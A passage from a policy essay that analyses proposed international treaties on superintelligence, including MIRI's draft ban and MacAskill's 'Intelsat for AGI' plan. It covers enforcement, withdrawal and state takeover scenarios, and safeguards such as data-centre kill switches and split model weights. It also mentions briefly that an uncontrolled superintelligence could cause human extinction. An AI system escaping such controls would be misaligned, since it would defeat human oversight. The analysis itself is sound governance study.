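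In one model, two states would each charge a 100 per cent tariff if they had no agreement. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. To support a 5 per cent cut, each state has to threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. Even if the threatened punishment lasts forever, the deepest cut they can sustain is about 37 per cent.

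Several well-known treaties are quite shallow on this measure. SALT II, a US-Soviet arms agreement, cut the number of missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is usually considered a great success, but most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it. Trade agreements did become deeper, and their enforcement became stronger as well. Under the old rules, a state that lost a dispute could block the ruling, but World Trade Organization members can block one only if they all agree.

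The Washington Naval Treaty was much deeper, and several parties violated it. Japan did so systematically and often secretly, and one of its cruisers was 20 per cent larger than announced. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000.

Downs and colleagues admit that their measure of depth is crude and that some deep agreements, such as the INF Treaty, have worked without much enforcement. They suspect that this and other arms treaties from the end of the Cold War look deeper than they were, because the Soviet system that might have built the weapons was about to disappear.

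A ban on superintelligence would be very deep for a state close to building it, but shallow for most countries, which have no prospect of doing so. Even if nearly 200 parties complied almost perfectly for a decade, we would therefore learn little about what the one or two leading states would do after a breakthrough. The ban would also be shallower for a leading state that was already too worried about the dangers to build superintelligence.

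### Refusing to give up control in the first place

Other people oppose these treaties because they don't want their country to give up control of AI at all. They would probably like an enforceable treaty even less, because their country couldn't get out of it. People who only doubt that states will keep their word might gladly sign a treaty that the parties could enforce, so better inspections could win them over, but inspections wouldn't answer the objection to giving up control.

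The current US government comes closest to holding this second view. Kratsios, the White House science director, has warned against global governance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's insistence that the United States is leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so". Neither man was rejecting a particular treaty on superintelligence, but it is hard to see how a government could stand by both statements and also hand control to an international body.

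The two objections can reinforce each other. A government that wants to stay ahead can cite the commitment problem as a respectable reason not to sign. When it announces that it intends to stay ahead, other governments have more reason to doubt that it would honour a treaty later.

### Where the argument is weakest

AI may never give one state decisive capability. Fearon, among others, doubts that it will, and argues in a chapter of the Perry World House volume that even superintelligence is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A perfect missile shield would not stop a rival from smuggling warheads into the country's cities. A strike on a rival's nuclear forces would require an enormous number of things to go right, and nobody can test such an operation in advance. Even with a brilliant weapon design, factories still have to build the weapon and military organisations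 have to adopt it before anyone can use it.

*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* similarly argues that if a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal, the remaining 5 per cent could still do unacceptable damage. Pimpale (2026) disagrees, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could let one state disarm its nuclear rivals. Nobody can settle this by experiment, and much depends on the size of the lead assumed.

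In the compliance model, nuclear weapons make C very large. If punishment would cost Norland 5,000 instead of 80, a 10 per cent chance of it has an expected cost of 500, far more than the 40 that Norland would gain. But here p is the chance that another state would start a nuclear war over a broken AI treaty. If that chance is one in a thousand, the expected cost is only 5.

Fearon expects nuclear weapons to help a state resist coercion on its "truly vital interests". National survival is one of these, but a vote in a joint AI project probably isn't. Nuclear deterrence could therefore stop Norland from conquering its nuclear-armed rivals without making it share control with them. It would do less for parties with no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on their behalf.

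Norland could also have decisive capability without anyone being sure of it. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are imprecise. Norland's leaders might keep the treaty because they weren't confident they could get away with breaking it. The other parties might also be easier to reassure. Patell and Guest note that rivals may doubt that decisive capability is possible, that the leading state is about to gain it, or that the state would use it against them. A modest commitment could then be enough to keep them from drastic action.

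This uncertainty can also make things worse. If each side overestimates its own strength, both may go to war expecting to win. Other states may also fail to notice the danger until it is too late to respond. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that the current approach to AI will lead to superintelligence, so an American breakthrough might take them by surprise.

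Finally, several states might make the same progress at about the same time. Delaney argues that being a week ahead would not bring supremacy, because supremacy depends on the size of the gap in capability. The follower might keep up by stealing the leader's models. Brundage thinks that, by default, other states will not be far behind, because AI companies can't yet protect their systems from sophisticated government hackers. Norland would then face rivals that could still punish it, and p would stay high.

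But the chips available to run a stolen model limit how useful it is. If an intelligence explosion depends on running millions of copies of an AI researcher, a state with a tenth of Norland's computing power could have the same model and still fall further behind every month.

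## Banning superintelligence before any state has it

One answer to the sceptics is to bring a treaty into force before any state has decisive capability, while the leading state still needs other countries and they could punish it for cheating.

The fullest plan of this kind is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist yet.

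### Why stop so early

Nobody knows how much further AI can advance before it becomes superintelligent. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares this to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver gets closer to the edge every second but can't see where it is. Before training a model, developers can't reliably predict what it will be able to do, so the draft limits the amount of training rather than the model's abilities.

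An early ban is also easier to check. While no dangerous model exists, inspectors only have to make sure that nobody is training one, and people can go on using existing models. Once there is a dangerous model, or one that can automate AI research, inspectors would also have to check how people use it. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously good enough to automate AI research. Models have improved a great deal since, so an agreement negotiated now might need to limit the use of AI as well as its training.

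The draft also rests on a belief that superintelligence built with present methods could well cause human extinction, which affects the commitment problem. Scher argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence that its makers could not control would kill them too. If Norland's leaders agree, V, the prize in the compliance model, is negative and they have no reason to cheat. But if their researchers one day say they can control superintelligence, the prize will look valuable again, so a ban meant to last for decades can't rely on fear alone.

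### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Parties must prevent any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval, and inspectors can examine the code and data. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of an existing model may use at most 10²³ FLOP.

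Developers had already exceeded this ceiling. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Members could keep running those models but could not train bigger successors.

To enforce the ceiling, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each party must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities it has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A developer with that many chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A developer with 100,000 would reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours.

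Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Inspectors would watch the facilities in person and through cameras, measure their power use and rerun samples of the declared work. If inspectors couldn't verify what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

Limits on chips alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would need only 10²² FLOP a little over four years from now, and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on better AI chips, and on ways to spread a training run over many small sites. Parties may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.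 Work on specialised systems, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

Checking compliance with the research ban would be harder than counting chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies had only about 5,000 technical staff in total in 2025, which makes this monitoring more practical. Scher still calls it one of the plan's weak points. A few people working on a new idea with ordinary computers would leave very little for satellites or inspectors to find.

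### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, as its first and perhaps only members. The Council would set policy, approve short-notice inspections and appoint the director-general of a Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate the inspectors and propose changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

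The Council acts by consensus, so either government can block a decision. The two governments can also amend the agreement on their own. Other parties may recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. Even a medium-sized training run in France would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, spread power more widely. It had a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and every party had a vote at an annual conference. A majority of the council could order an inspection of an American or Chinese site. Under the November 2025 draft, the United States and China must both agree to an inspection, so each can veto one on its own territory.

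Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council because it can respond more quickly and reflects who leads in AI. They expect the two governments to trust their own spies more than any international body. Each government would run its own verification, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both.

### What Article XV demands of a state that leaves

Article XV begins conventionally. The agreement has unlimited duration, but an extraordinary-events clause lets a state withdraw with twelve months' notice. In one respect the clause is looser than the ABM Treaty's, because the withdrawing state doesn't have to describe the events.

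Unusually, the state must use those twelve months to help the Council's members and the technical body certify that, once out, it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI. Norland would have to send all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips abroad, into custody that the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. The draft defines advanced chips broadly enough to include many ordinary chips for phones and cars, so a country with a semiconductor industry could lose much of it.

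Norland would apparently lose some existing AI too. The certificate has to cover the deployment of systems above the thresholds, and many of the large models that members could keep running exceed those thresholds. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they could readily find in past treaties.

Other articles limit in advance what a party could do if it withdrew. A party can buy chipmaking equipment only if the whole Council agrees, and the Council has to consider how likely the buyer is to withdraw. The Council may also cap the yearly production of AI chips, so that no party can stockpile them and use them to develop superintelligence soon after leaving.

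However, Article XV doesn't make the exit depend on the certificate. Suppose that Norland gives notice, refuses to hand over its chips and waits. It has breached the agreement, but nothing in the article keeps it in after the twelve months are up. The negotiators could postpone its exit until the inspectors had finished, which would at least keep Norland legally bound. The draft relies on the threat in Article XII instead.

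### Whom Article XII lets the parties attack

Under Article XII, parties may take "Protective Actions" if they have credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or is about to start. They may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or use military force to destroy its hardware. Except in an emergency, they must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must stop when the threat does. Parties may not use it to take territory or change a government.

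The target can be a party, a state that never joined or a private group. Under Article XV, a state remains a possible target after it withdraws. The evidence doesn't have to show a system close to superintelligence, because the draft treats unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Norland could in principle expose itself to attack by training a model smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Bombing a data centre over such a model would hardly be proportionate, but the state that acts is the first to judge proportionality.

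A party can act without the Council's permission. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can call for sanctions if it finds the action unjustified. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

Parties also promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action or regard it as a provocation. Read literally, this promise binds the target as well. So while Norland is a party, it has agreed not to strike back if another party destroys its illegal data centre. If it left, it would be free of that promise but could still be attacked.

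These provisions probably wouldn't make an attack lawful. They invoke Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not obviously an armed attack. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the threat may require states to act first. But the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The parties' position would be weakest against a state that never signed, because they couldn't argue that it had consented.

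States sometimes attack or sabotage other states' facilities anyway. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and they had reportedly worked together on Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. The drafters put the threat in writing because they think it will deter more effectively if everyone knows about it.

### Is this still a right to withdraw?

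MIRI's *Summary* describes Article XV as a process for "orderly withdrawal", one of several provisions meant to give states an alternative to war. Norland has a formal right to leave. Nobody can refuse its notice, and after a year it no longer has to report its research or admit inspectors. But it still can't do what the treaty forbids, and it has far fewer chips than it had as a member. States normally leave a treaty to regain freedom of action, but Norland would regain very little.

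The other parties would want this if Norland were leaving to exploit a breakthrough. But a state might instead want to leave because an outsider is developing frontier AI, which was Finke's main reason for allowing exit. Under the MIRI draft, such a state would have to dismantle the data centres it needed to catch up, so its only real option would be to stay and help stop the outsider.

Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger that a secret project succeeds despite the ban against the danger of nullifying the ban and building superintelligence themselves. Under Article XV, no state can lawfully nullify the ban on its own. The United States and China would have to change the agreement together.

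Miotti's compute-cap treaty of 2023 has the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and an ordinary exit clause:

| | MIRI draft | Compute-cap treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events, as judged by the leaving state | The same |
| Reasons in the notice | None required | A statement of the events |
| Notice period | 12 months | 6 months |
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | Large clusters and advanced equipment go into approved custody or become unusable | The leaving state keeps everything |
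| After the exit | The state remains open to Protective Actions | No special provision |

Under the compute-cap treaty, Norland could give notice, spend six months enlarging its data centres and begin a forbidden training run on the day its withdrawal took effect. The other parties could still impose sanctions or stop selling it chips, but the treaty would give them no special means of stopping the run.

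The compute-cap treaty is easier to accept for the same reason. It needs only two ratifications to enter into force, and it leaves setting up an inspection agency to later negotiations. A government could sign it without deciding how much access to give foreign inspectors to its laboratories, or what it would do if a rival withdrew.

### Chips as a reason to join

MIRI argues that states would be better off inside the agreement than outside it. It says members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Outsiders could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members might also ban imports of outsiders' AI services, impose sanctions and sabotage prohibited projects. Since chips wear out and go out of date, an outsider's existing stock would be worth less each year.

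This is a good offer for a country that imports its chips and has no leading AI laboratory. It would give up very little that it was likely to do anyway, and it would lose its supply of chips if it stayed out or later left. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, which slightly weakens the incentive to join and stay, but the coalition could end that access too.

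The offer gives the United States and China much less reason to join, because they would supply most of the benefits and carry out most of the threats. They would need another reason, probably fear of superintelligence or fear that the other would build it first. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would require the United States to give up its technological lead, which its present government strongly wants to keep.

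MIRI also points out that members who want to leave pose an especially large risk, because the coalition would probably include the countries with most of the world's AI hardware. Access to other members' chips gives a country little reason to stay if it has plenty of its own.

For states worried about this, Scher and colleagues list stronger measures that they left out of the draft. One is to place key data centres in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew. The gap in Article XV would then matter much less, because Norland would not hold the chips it was required to hand over. It might copy its models and take them home, but it would have few chips to run them on.

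Both the United States and China would need to trust the host country, which would have to resist pressure from either of them and the temptation to keep the chips for itself. The arrangement would work only if nearly all of a state's large clusters were abroad, because a government that kept a big reserve at home for its military could leave the treaty and use that reserve to continue AI development.

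### Would the exit terms keep states out?

A government may decline to join a treaty that requires it to surrender its chips if it withdraws. The ban would be expensive even without these terms. The market for the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out was worth about $10 billion, and Scher guesses that the AI industry is about thirty times larger.

MIRI replies that refusing to sign would not protect a state from Protective Actions or secure its supply of chips. This is convincing for a country that depends on imports, but less so for one with a million chips and its own factories. If that country never joins, it keeps them unless someone takes them by force, whereas joining would commit it to giving them up if it later left.

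Harsh terms protect each member of the treaty from the others. If the American and Chinese governments were both frightened enough to stop pursuing superintelligence, each would mostly worry that the other might start again, and an easy exit would increase that worry. They could also accept the terms in stages. Scher and colleagues propose starting with joint pledges and chip tracking, then moving to advance notice of large training runs, and setting binding limits only after the two sides have tested their inspections.

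Others may think the terms too mild, because the chips would still exist. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s could complete a run a thousand times larger than the ceiling in about four months. If the parties scrapped their chips and factories, a state that wanted to restart might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version to preserve the benefits of existing AI. They are optimistic that inspections would work and that the parties would be willing to enforce the rules. If the parties were unwilling, a year's notice would not help much.

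### How it looks to everyone else

To a government outside the Council, the agreement could easily look like a power grab. Two countries would decide who may train a large model, change the rules between themselves and reserve the right to attack states that had never agreed to it. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. That description may help explain the agreement to Washington and Beijing, but it is unlikely to reassure anyone who expects to be a target.

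The draft allows the Council to expand and requires a public explanation of every Protective Action. Its supporters can also argue that a race would concentrate power even more, since a handful of people at one company might end up controlling superintelligence. These points favor the agreement over a race, but they don't justify denying India or Brazil a vote in it. The earlier version shows that a ban can be written with a larger council.

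### A ban with no end date

The ban's unlimited duration is also a difficulty, because a state may be willing to stop for ten years but not forever. The longer the ban lasts, the more often its leaders will ask what they are waiting for. Scher and colleagues intend the ban to end once superintelligence can be built safely, and their commentary suggests some conditions, including a research field with years of success at keeping AI under control.

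The fifteen articles include none of these conditions, though. The Council could lift the ban by amendment, but either member could refuse indefinitely, perhaps because it was behind and preferred the status quo. Miotti would at least let an international agency lift the moratorium if the agency has compelling evidence that it can build such systems safely.

### When one of the enforcers leaves

If Norland were the United States or China instead of an ordinary party, it would keep its seat on the Council during its year of notice, because the draft doesn't suspend the vote of a member that is leaving. It could veto inspections of its own sites, and even the choice of where its own chips would go, since that needs the Council's approval. After that year, the other government would be the only original member left.

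The agreement's main safeguard is that a party can act without the Council. If American intelligence found a secret Chinese project, the United States could take Protective Actions on its own, and China could do the same against a secret American project. This avoids the veto, but enforcing the agreement against either of its leading parties would mean one nuclear power attacking another's data centres.

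A proposal by eva b on LessWrong would have the ban enforced by middle powers, meaning states with some influence but no prospect of winning the race. They would form a coalition to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence, and could use MIRI's rules on training, chips and research for verification. The enforcers would then no longer be the states most likely to defect. But they would be much weaker than the states they had to deter, and a superpower could put pressure on them one at a time.

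## Sharing control of one international project

A ban gives up the benefits of superintelligence for as long as it lasts. Some people would rather have states build the technology together, under rules that stop any single state from controlling it. The most detailed plan of this kind is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. It includes a plain-English treaty for a joint project called "Intelsat for AGI", which would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong and offers them to give others something concrete to criticise.

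Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and letting the United States make the rest. This should make the plan easier for Washington to accept and the project quicker to run. But the other countries would be entrusting superintelligence to a project that one member mostly controls, so they need to know that the United States couldn't rewrite the rules or take over the project.

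### What members and outsiders would get

The project would have nine founders. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply chain. China is not a founder because MacAskill assumes that the United States would refuse to include it. Taiwan is also essential to the chip supply chain, but MacAskill leaves it out to improve the chances that China will join. China, Taiwan and very large companies could buy in later.

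Members contribute money, goods or services. They also promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approves and can verify that the model isn't gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and the project can change it. Unlike MIRI, which wants to stop everyone, MacAskill wants to reserve the most dangerous work for the project.

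The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but the project should get far enough ahead of its competitors to slow down, or stop for a few months, at the most dangerous points.

A country that doesn't join can still be "in good standing" if it verifiably respects the training limit and doesn't attack the members. It receives a share of the profits, can pay to use some of the project's models and can trade in AI products. The members also promise it a fair share of newly valuable resources and promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. They would stop all AI-related trade with any country not in good standing.

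For a country with no prospect of building AGI, this is a way to stay on good terms with the project while giving up little. Members get little more, apart from votes, a return on their investment and the right to buy the best chips. But the promise about sovereignty is the kind that Fearon's rising state could not make convincingly. If the project gained decisive capability, outsiders could not enforce that promise.

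### Counting the votes

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would be for countries in good standing, and the project would sell the last 23 per cent in stages to later members. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies couldn't vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block them alone.

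Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include which company to hire, what limits to put on the AI's goals, when to deploy a model and whether a country is in good standing. In the treaty text, amending and enforcing the treaty are also major decisions.

If states buy all the shares on sale, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points for a major decision, which the other founders could supply only if nearly all eight agreed. If companies buy the whole 23 per cent instead, those shares carry no votes. The United States then has 52 of the remaining 77, or about 67.5 per cent, and can pass a major decision alone. It would reach exactly two-thirds if companies bought 22 per cent.

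The United States might even start in this position. Before the project sells any of the 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity has owners. The draft leaves open whether unsold shares count towards the total. If they don't, the United States would have the same 67.5 per cent on the first day.

It is also unclear whether countries in good standing can vote with their reserved equity if they aren't members. The draft makes votes proportional to equity but lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership. The possibilities are:

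| Who buys the 23% | Does the reserved 10% vote? | US share of votes | Two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Yes | 52.0% | No |
| States | No | 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | Yes |

In MacAskill's main text, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight. The treaty text omits this rule. If governments adopted that text, the United States could end up able to amend the treaty by itself and then abolish any remaining limits on its power. An amendment doesn't normally bind a state that rejects it, but a treaty can provide otherwise, and this one puts amendments to a vote.

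The founders' rule would stop the United States from passing major decisions alone. But with 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could still block any major decision, including one to punish its own breach, so the other countries couldn't enforce the treaty against it.

The original Intelsat had a neater rule for important decisions. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) required the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States, as the largest member, therefore always needed votes from other members, however large its share. Copying this rule would solve the problem of company shares, although the United States would still have a veto.

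### Safeguards against an American takeover

The voting rules are useful only while the United States obeys them. MacAskill's main worry here is that the country might build AGI with its partners and then seize the data centres. The plan would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, so that seizing the data centres on US soil would yield only half the chips.

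That might still be enough. American companies would own many chips outside the project, since the treaty limits large training runs but not chip ownership. The other founders' half might be spread over eight countries, whose governments would have to decide quickly how to use it.

The leaders of all the founding members would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. If one of them acted in time, the United States couldn't run the project's models on the project's chips. But the switches wouldn't affect any other chips, and American engineers with access to the buildings might find a way to disable the switches before a takeover. Using a switch would also shut down a project the other founders had paid for, so they might hesitate if it was unclear whether the United States was attempting a takeover.

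MacAskill doesn't specify how many leaders have to agree to halt the project. If one is enough, New Zealand could halt it over an unrelated dispute. If it takes six of the nine, the United States could keep the data centres running by winning over three other founders.

In the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept the switches. Under a milder alternative, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. After a takeover, the United States would lose its partners' chips but keep the rest.

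The last safeguard protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The project would encrypt them and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of pieces recovers it but any smaller number reveals nothing about it. If the United States stole a stored model, it would be unable to use it. But a data centre has to decrypt a model to run it, so a government that controls the building could try to copy the decrypted version.

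None of these measures would stop the United States from rebuilding the project at home. The company doing the work would probably be American, and its staff would know how to train the models. A million H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about twelve days, by the figures in MIRI's draft. The project's best model would probably need a bigger run, but the researchers would already know what worked. The Netherlands and Japan could stop selling chipmaking equipment to the United States, but this would not affect the chips it already had.

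Imperfect safeguards can still be enough. In the compliance model, suppose that the prize is worth 100 and the United States gets 52 by staying in the project. If it attempts a takeover, it wins the whole prize with probability q and nothing otherwise, and it expects to lose 8 through punishment. The attempt is worth 100q − 8, which is more than 52 only if q is above 60 per cent, so safeguards that reduced the chance of success to one half would be enough. But if American leaders cared more about sole control than about profit, a 52 per cent stake would be worth less to them and the safeguards would have to be stronger.

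The treaty text includes the division of computing power but doesn't mention kill switches or split weights. It also suggests designing the AI not to be loyal to any single country or person. Such a model might refuse to help with a takeover, if the training worked and the new owners couldn't retrain it.

### A treaty with no exit clause

MacAskill's treaty has no withdrawal clause. It is only a sketch, so the omission may not be deliberate. But if governments ratified the text as it stands, whether a member could leave would depend on the vague test in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention.

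Waldock's distinction between founding treaties and disarmament treaties would not settle whether the United States could withdraw, because this treaty both founds an organisation and restricts dangerous training. The United States could point out that the 1964 Intelsat agreement let members leave on three months' notice. The other members could reply that negotiators who copied so much from Intelsat must have left that clause out deliberately.

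If the United States won this argument, it would have to give at least twelve months' notice, after which the training limit would no longer bind it. Under the draft, the project owns its models, but who owns the chips and what happens to the data centres in a country that leaves are left open. Intelsat could settle such matters with money. A departing member paid its debts and a share of the cost of existing contracts, and the remaining members' shares increased to replace its own. An AGI project could redistribute the American equity in the same way, but the remaining members would control a project that had lost its largest funder, half of its data centres and probably the company that built its models.

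If the United States lost the argument, it might not need to leave. The treaty text gives it two-thirds of the votes, so it could amend the treaty to add an exit clause with no notice period, or to raise the training limit for itself.

A smaller member could leave with much less disruption. If Canada withdrew but still obeyed the training limit, it could become a country in good standing. It would lose its votes and its right to buy the best chips, but it could still trade in AI products and use some of the project's models. An unhappy member could therefore leave without becoming a rival. This option would be much less attractive to the United States, which could build its own models.

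Negotiators could add an exit clause requiring a country to shut down the project's chips on its territory before leaving. Like MIRI's Article XV, this clause would still depend on the other members' ability to make the country comply.

### What happened to Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone. It chose an international one because it wanted a victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains. It also worried that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress authorised a private company, COMSAT, to develop the system with other countries. The United States reached an interim agreement two years later by negotiating with a small group of allies.

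COMSAT, the American member, began with 61 per cent of the votes. Members that joined later could hold at most 17 per cent in total, and the original members' shares would shrink in proportion, so COMSAT's share couldn't fall below about 50.6 per cent. If the members were still deadlocked over certain decisions after sixty days, the votes required beyond COMSAT's own dropped from 12.5 percentage points to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the Europeans couldn't block those decisions forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

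The other countries accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to negotiate a permanent arrangement later. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. According to the United Nations treaty series, no member of the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and COMSAT's management contract would end after six years. The United States could still block an ordinary two-thirds vote. But a decision could also pass if all but three of the governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes, so the others could now overrule the United States.

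MacAskill's treaty is also interim, with definitive arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because the United States, its dominant member, kept its promise to renegotiate and gave up much of its control. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. As Forethought notes, the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI grows. In an intelligence explosion, it might have to renegotiate when it least needed its partners.

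Satellites also never gave one member the power to overwhelm the rest. Forethought leaves open whether a treaty could be enforceable against a member whose AI gave it that power. But the United States needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because of the chip supply chain. This gives the allies more bargaining power at the start, though they would lose some of it if the United States built up its own chip industry.

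Intelsat's end is less reassuring. According to *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, the United States began encouraging commercial competitors in the mid-1980s. They complained that Intelsat had legal immunity and often paid no tax. Intelsat's managers came to think that decisions among governments were too slow for a competitive market, and in 1999 they announced that Intelsat would privatise.

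The next year, Congress passed a law that made Intelsat's licences to serve the American market conditional on its privatisation. In July 2001 Intelsat, which by then had 148 member countries, transferred its satellites and financial assets to a private company. A small intergovernmental body remained to monitor the company's public service obligations.

The United States helped undermine Intelsat without withdrawing from it, by encouraging competitors and using access to its own market as leverage. It could undermine an international AGI project similarly by gradually moving money and researchers to American companies that stayed just below the training limit. The other members would find this harder to punish than a sudden takeover.

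### Would a joint project be better than an American one?

MacAskill thinks a joint project would be more legitimate than a US government project and more likely to share its benefits. One country or leader would also find it harder to use AGI to set up a dictatorship. Because several countries would contribute resources, the project might have a larger lead over its competitors, which would give it more time to deal with safety problems and less reason to rush into military uses.

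The main argument against a joint project is that involving more governments could add bureaucracy. The project might then fall behind its competitors, or make bad decisions and lose control of its AI. Letting the United States handle most decisions reduces this danger, but it weakens the checks that are the main reason for a joint project. Security could also suffer, because spies would have more governments and sites to target.

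The United States would get money, talent and a more secure supply of chips from its partners. The money could matter, since Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, or to build a rival, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill argues that these threats might not have to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little control. However, its partners would gain less from joining if it kept more of the control.

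China has even less reason to join. Even if it bought every share on sale, the nine founders could still outvote it on a major decision with their combined 67 per cent. Outside the project, it could keep its own laboratories and try to catch up. The project would then be in a race with China, and its members might not dare to use the pauses MacAskill hopes for.

Supporters of a ban raise the more basic objection that if nobody can control superintelligence, it matters very little who owns it, and larger training runs would only bring the danger closer. MacAskill answers that a project with a big enough lead could stop and wait for better safety methods. This is a good answer only if the project has such a lead and its members are willing to stop.

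MacAskill's support is tentative, and he has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, according to the version in Forethought's newsletter. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would make AI safe. Either would weaken the case for putting all frontier development into one project.

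### Selling shares instead

An alternative model, open global investment, would let people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Those companies would probably be American, and the US government would continue to regulate and tax them. Even rival states could invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent each. The model relies on ordinary company and property law, so it could start without a treaty, and unhappy investors could sell their shares.

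Foreign investors face the risk that the US government might nationalise a successful company or forbid it to sell its best products abroad. Supporters of the model want the government to promise not to nationalise the company, and want some data centres placed overseas. Data centres in the United States could be designed to stop working unless enough countries kept sending them a coded message, so that no single country could shut them down. Supporters also expect wealthy and influential Americans to defend the company because they would own shares in it.

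A treaty between governments doesn't provide that last protection. American shareholders could go to court, lobby Congress and oppose a takeover from inside the country. But a share sale doesn't stop China or anyone else from building superintelligence. It also doesn't solve the commitment problem, because a government with decisive capability could ignore its own investors as easily as its allies. And people with no money to invest would have no vote.

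## Promising to decide together later

The Intelsat plan would settle votes, equity and the location of data centres before anyone knows what superintelligence can do. Governments could instead agree now on when to meet and how to decide, and leave the rest until they know more. But by the time they meet, they may be far less equal than when they signed.

### A convention at the start of the explosion

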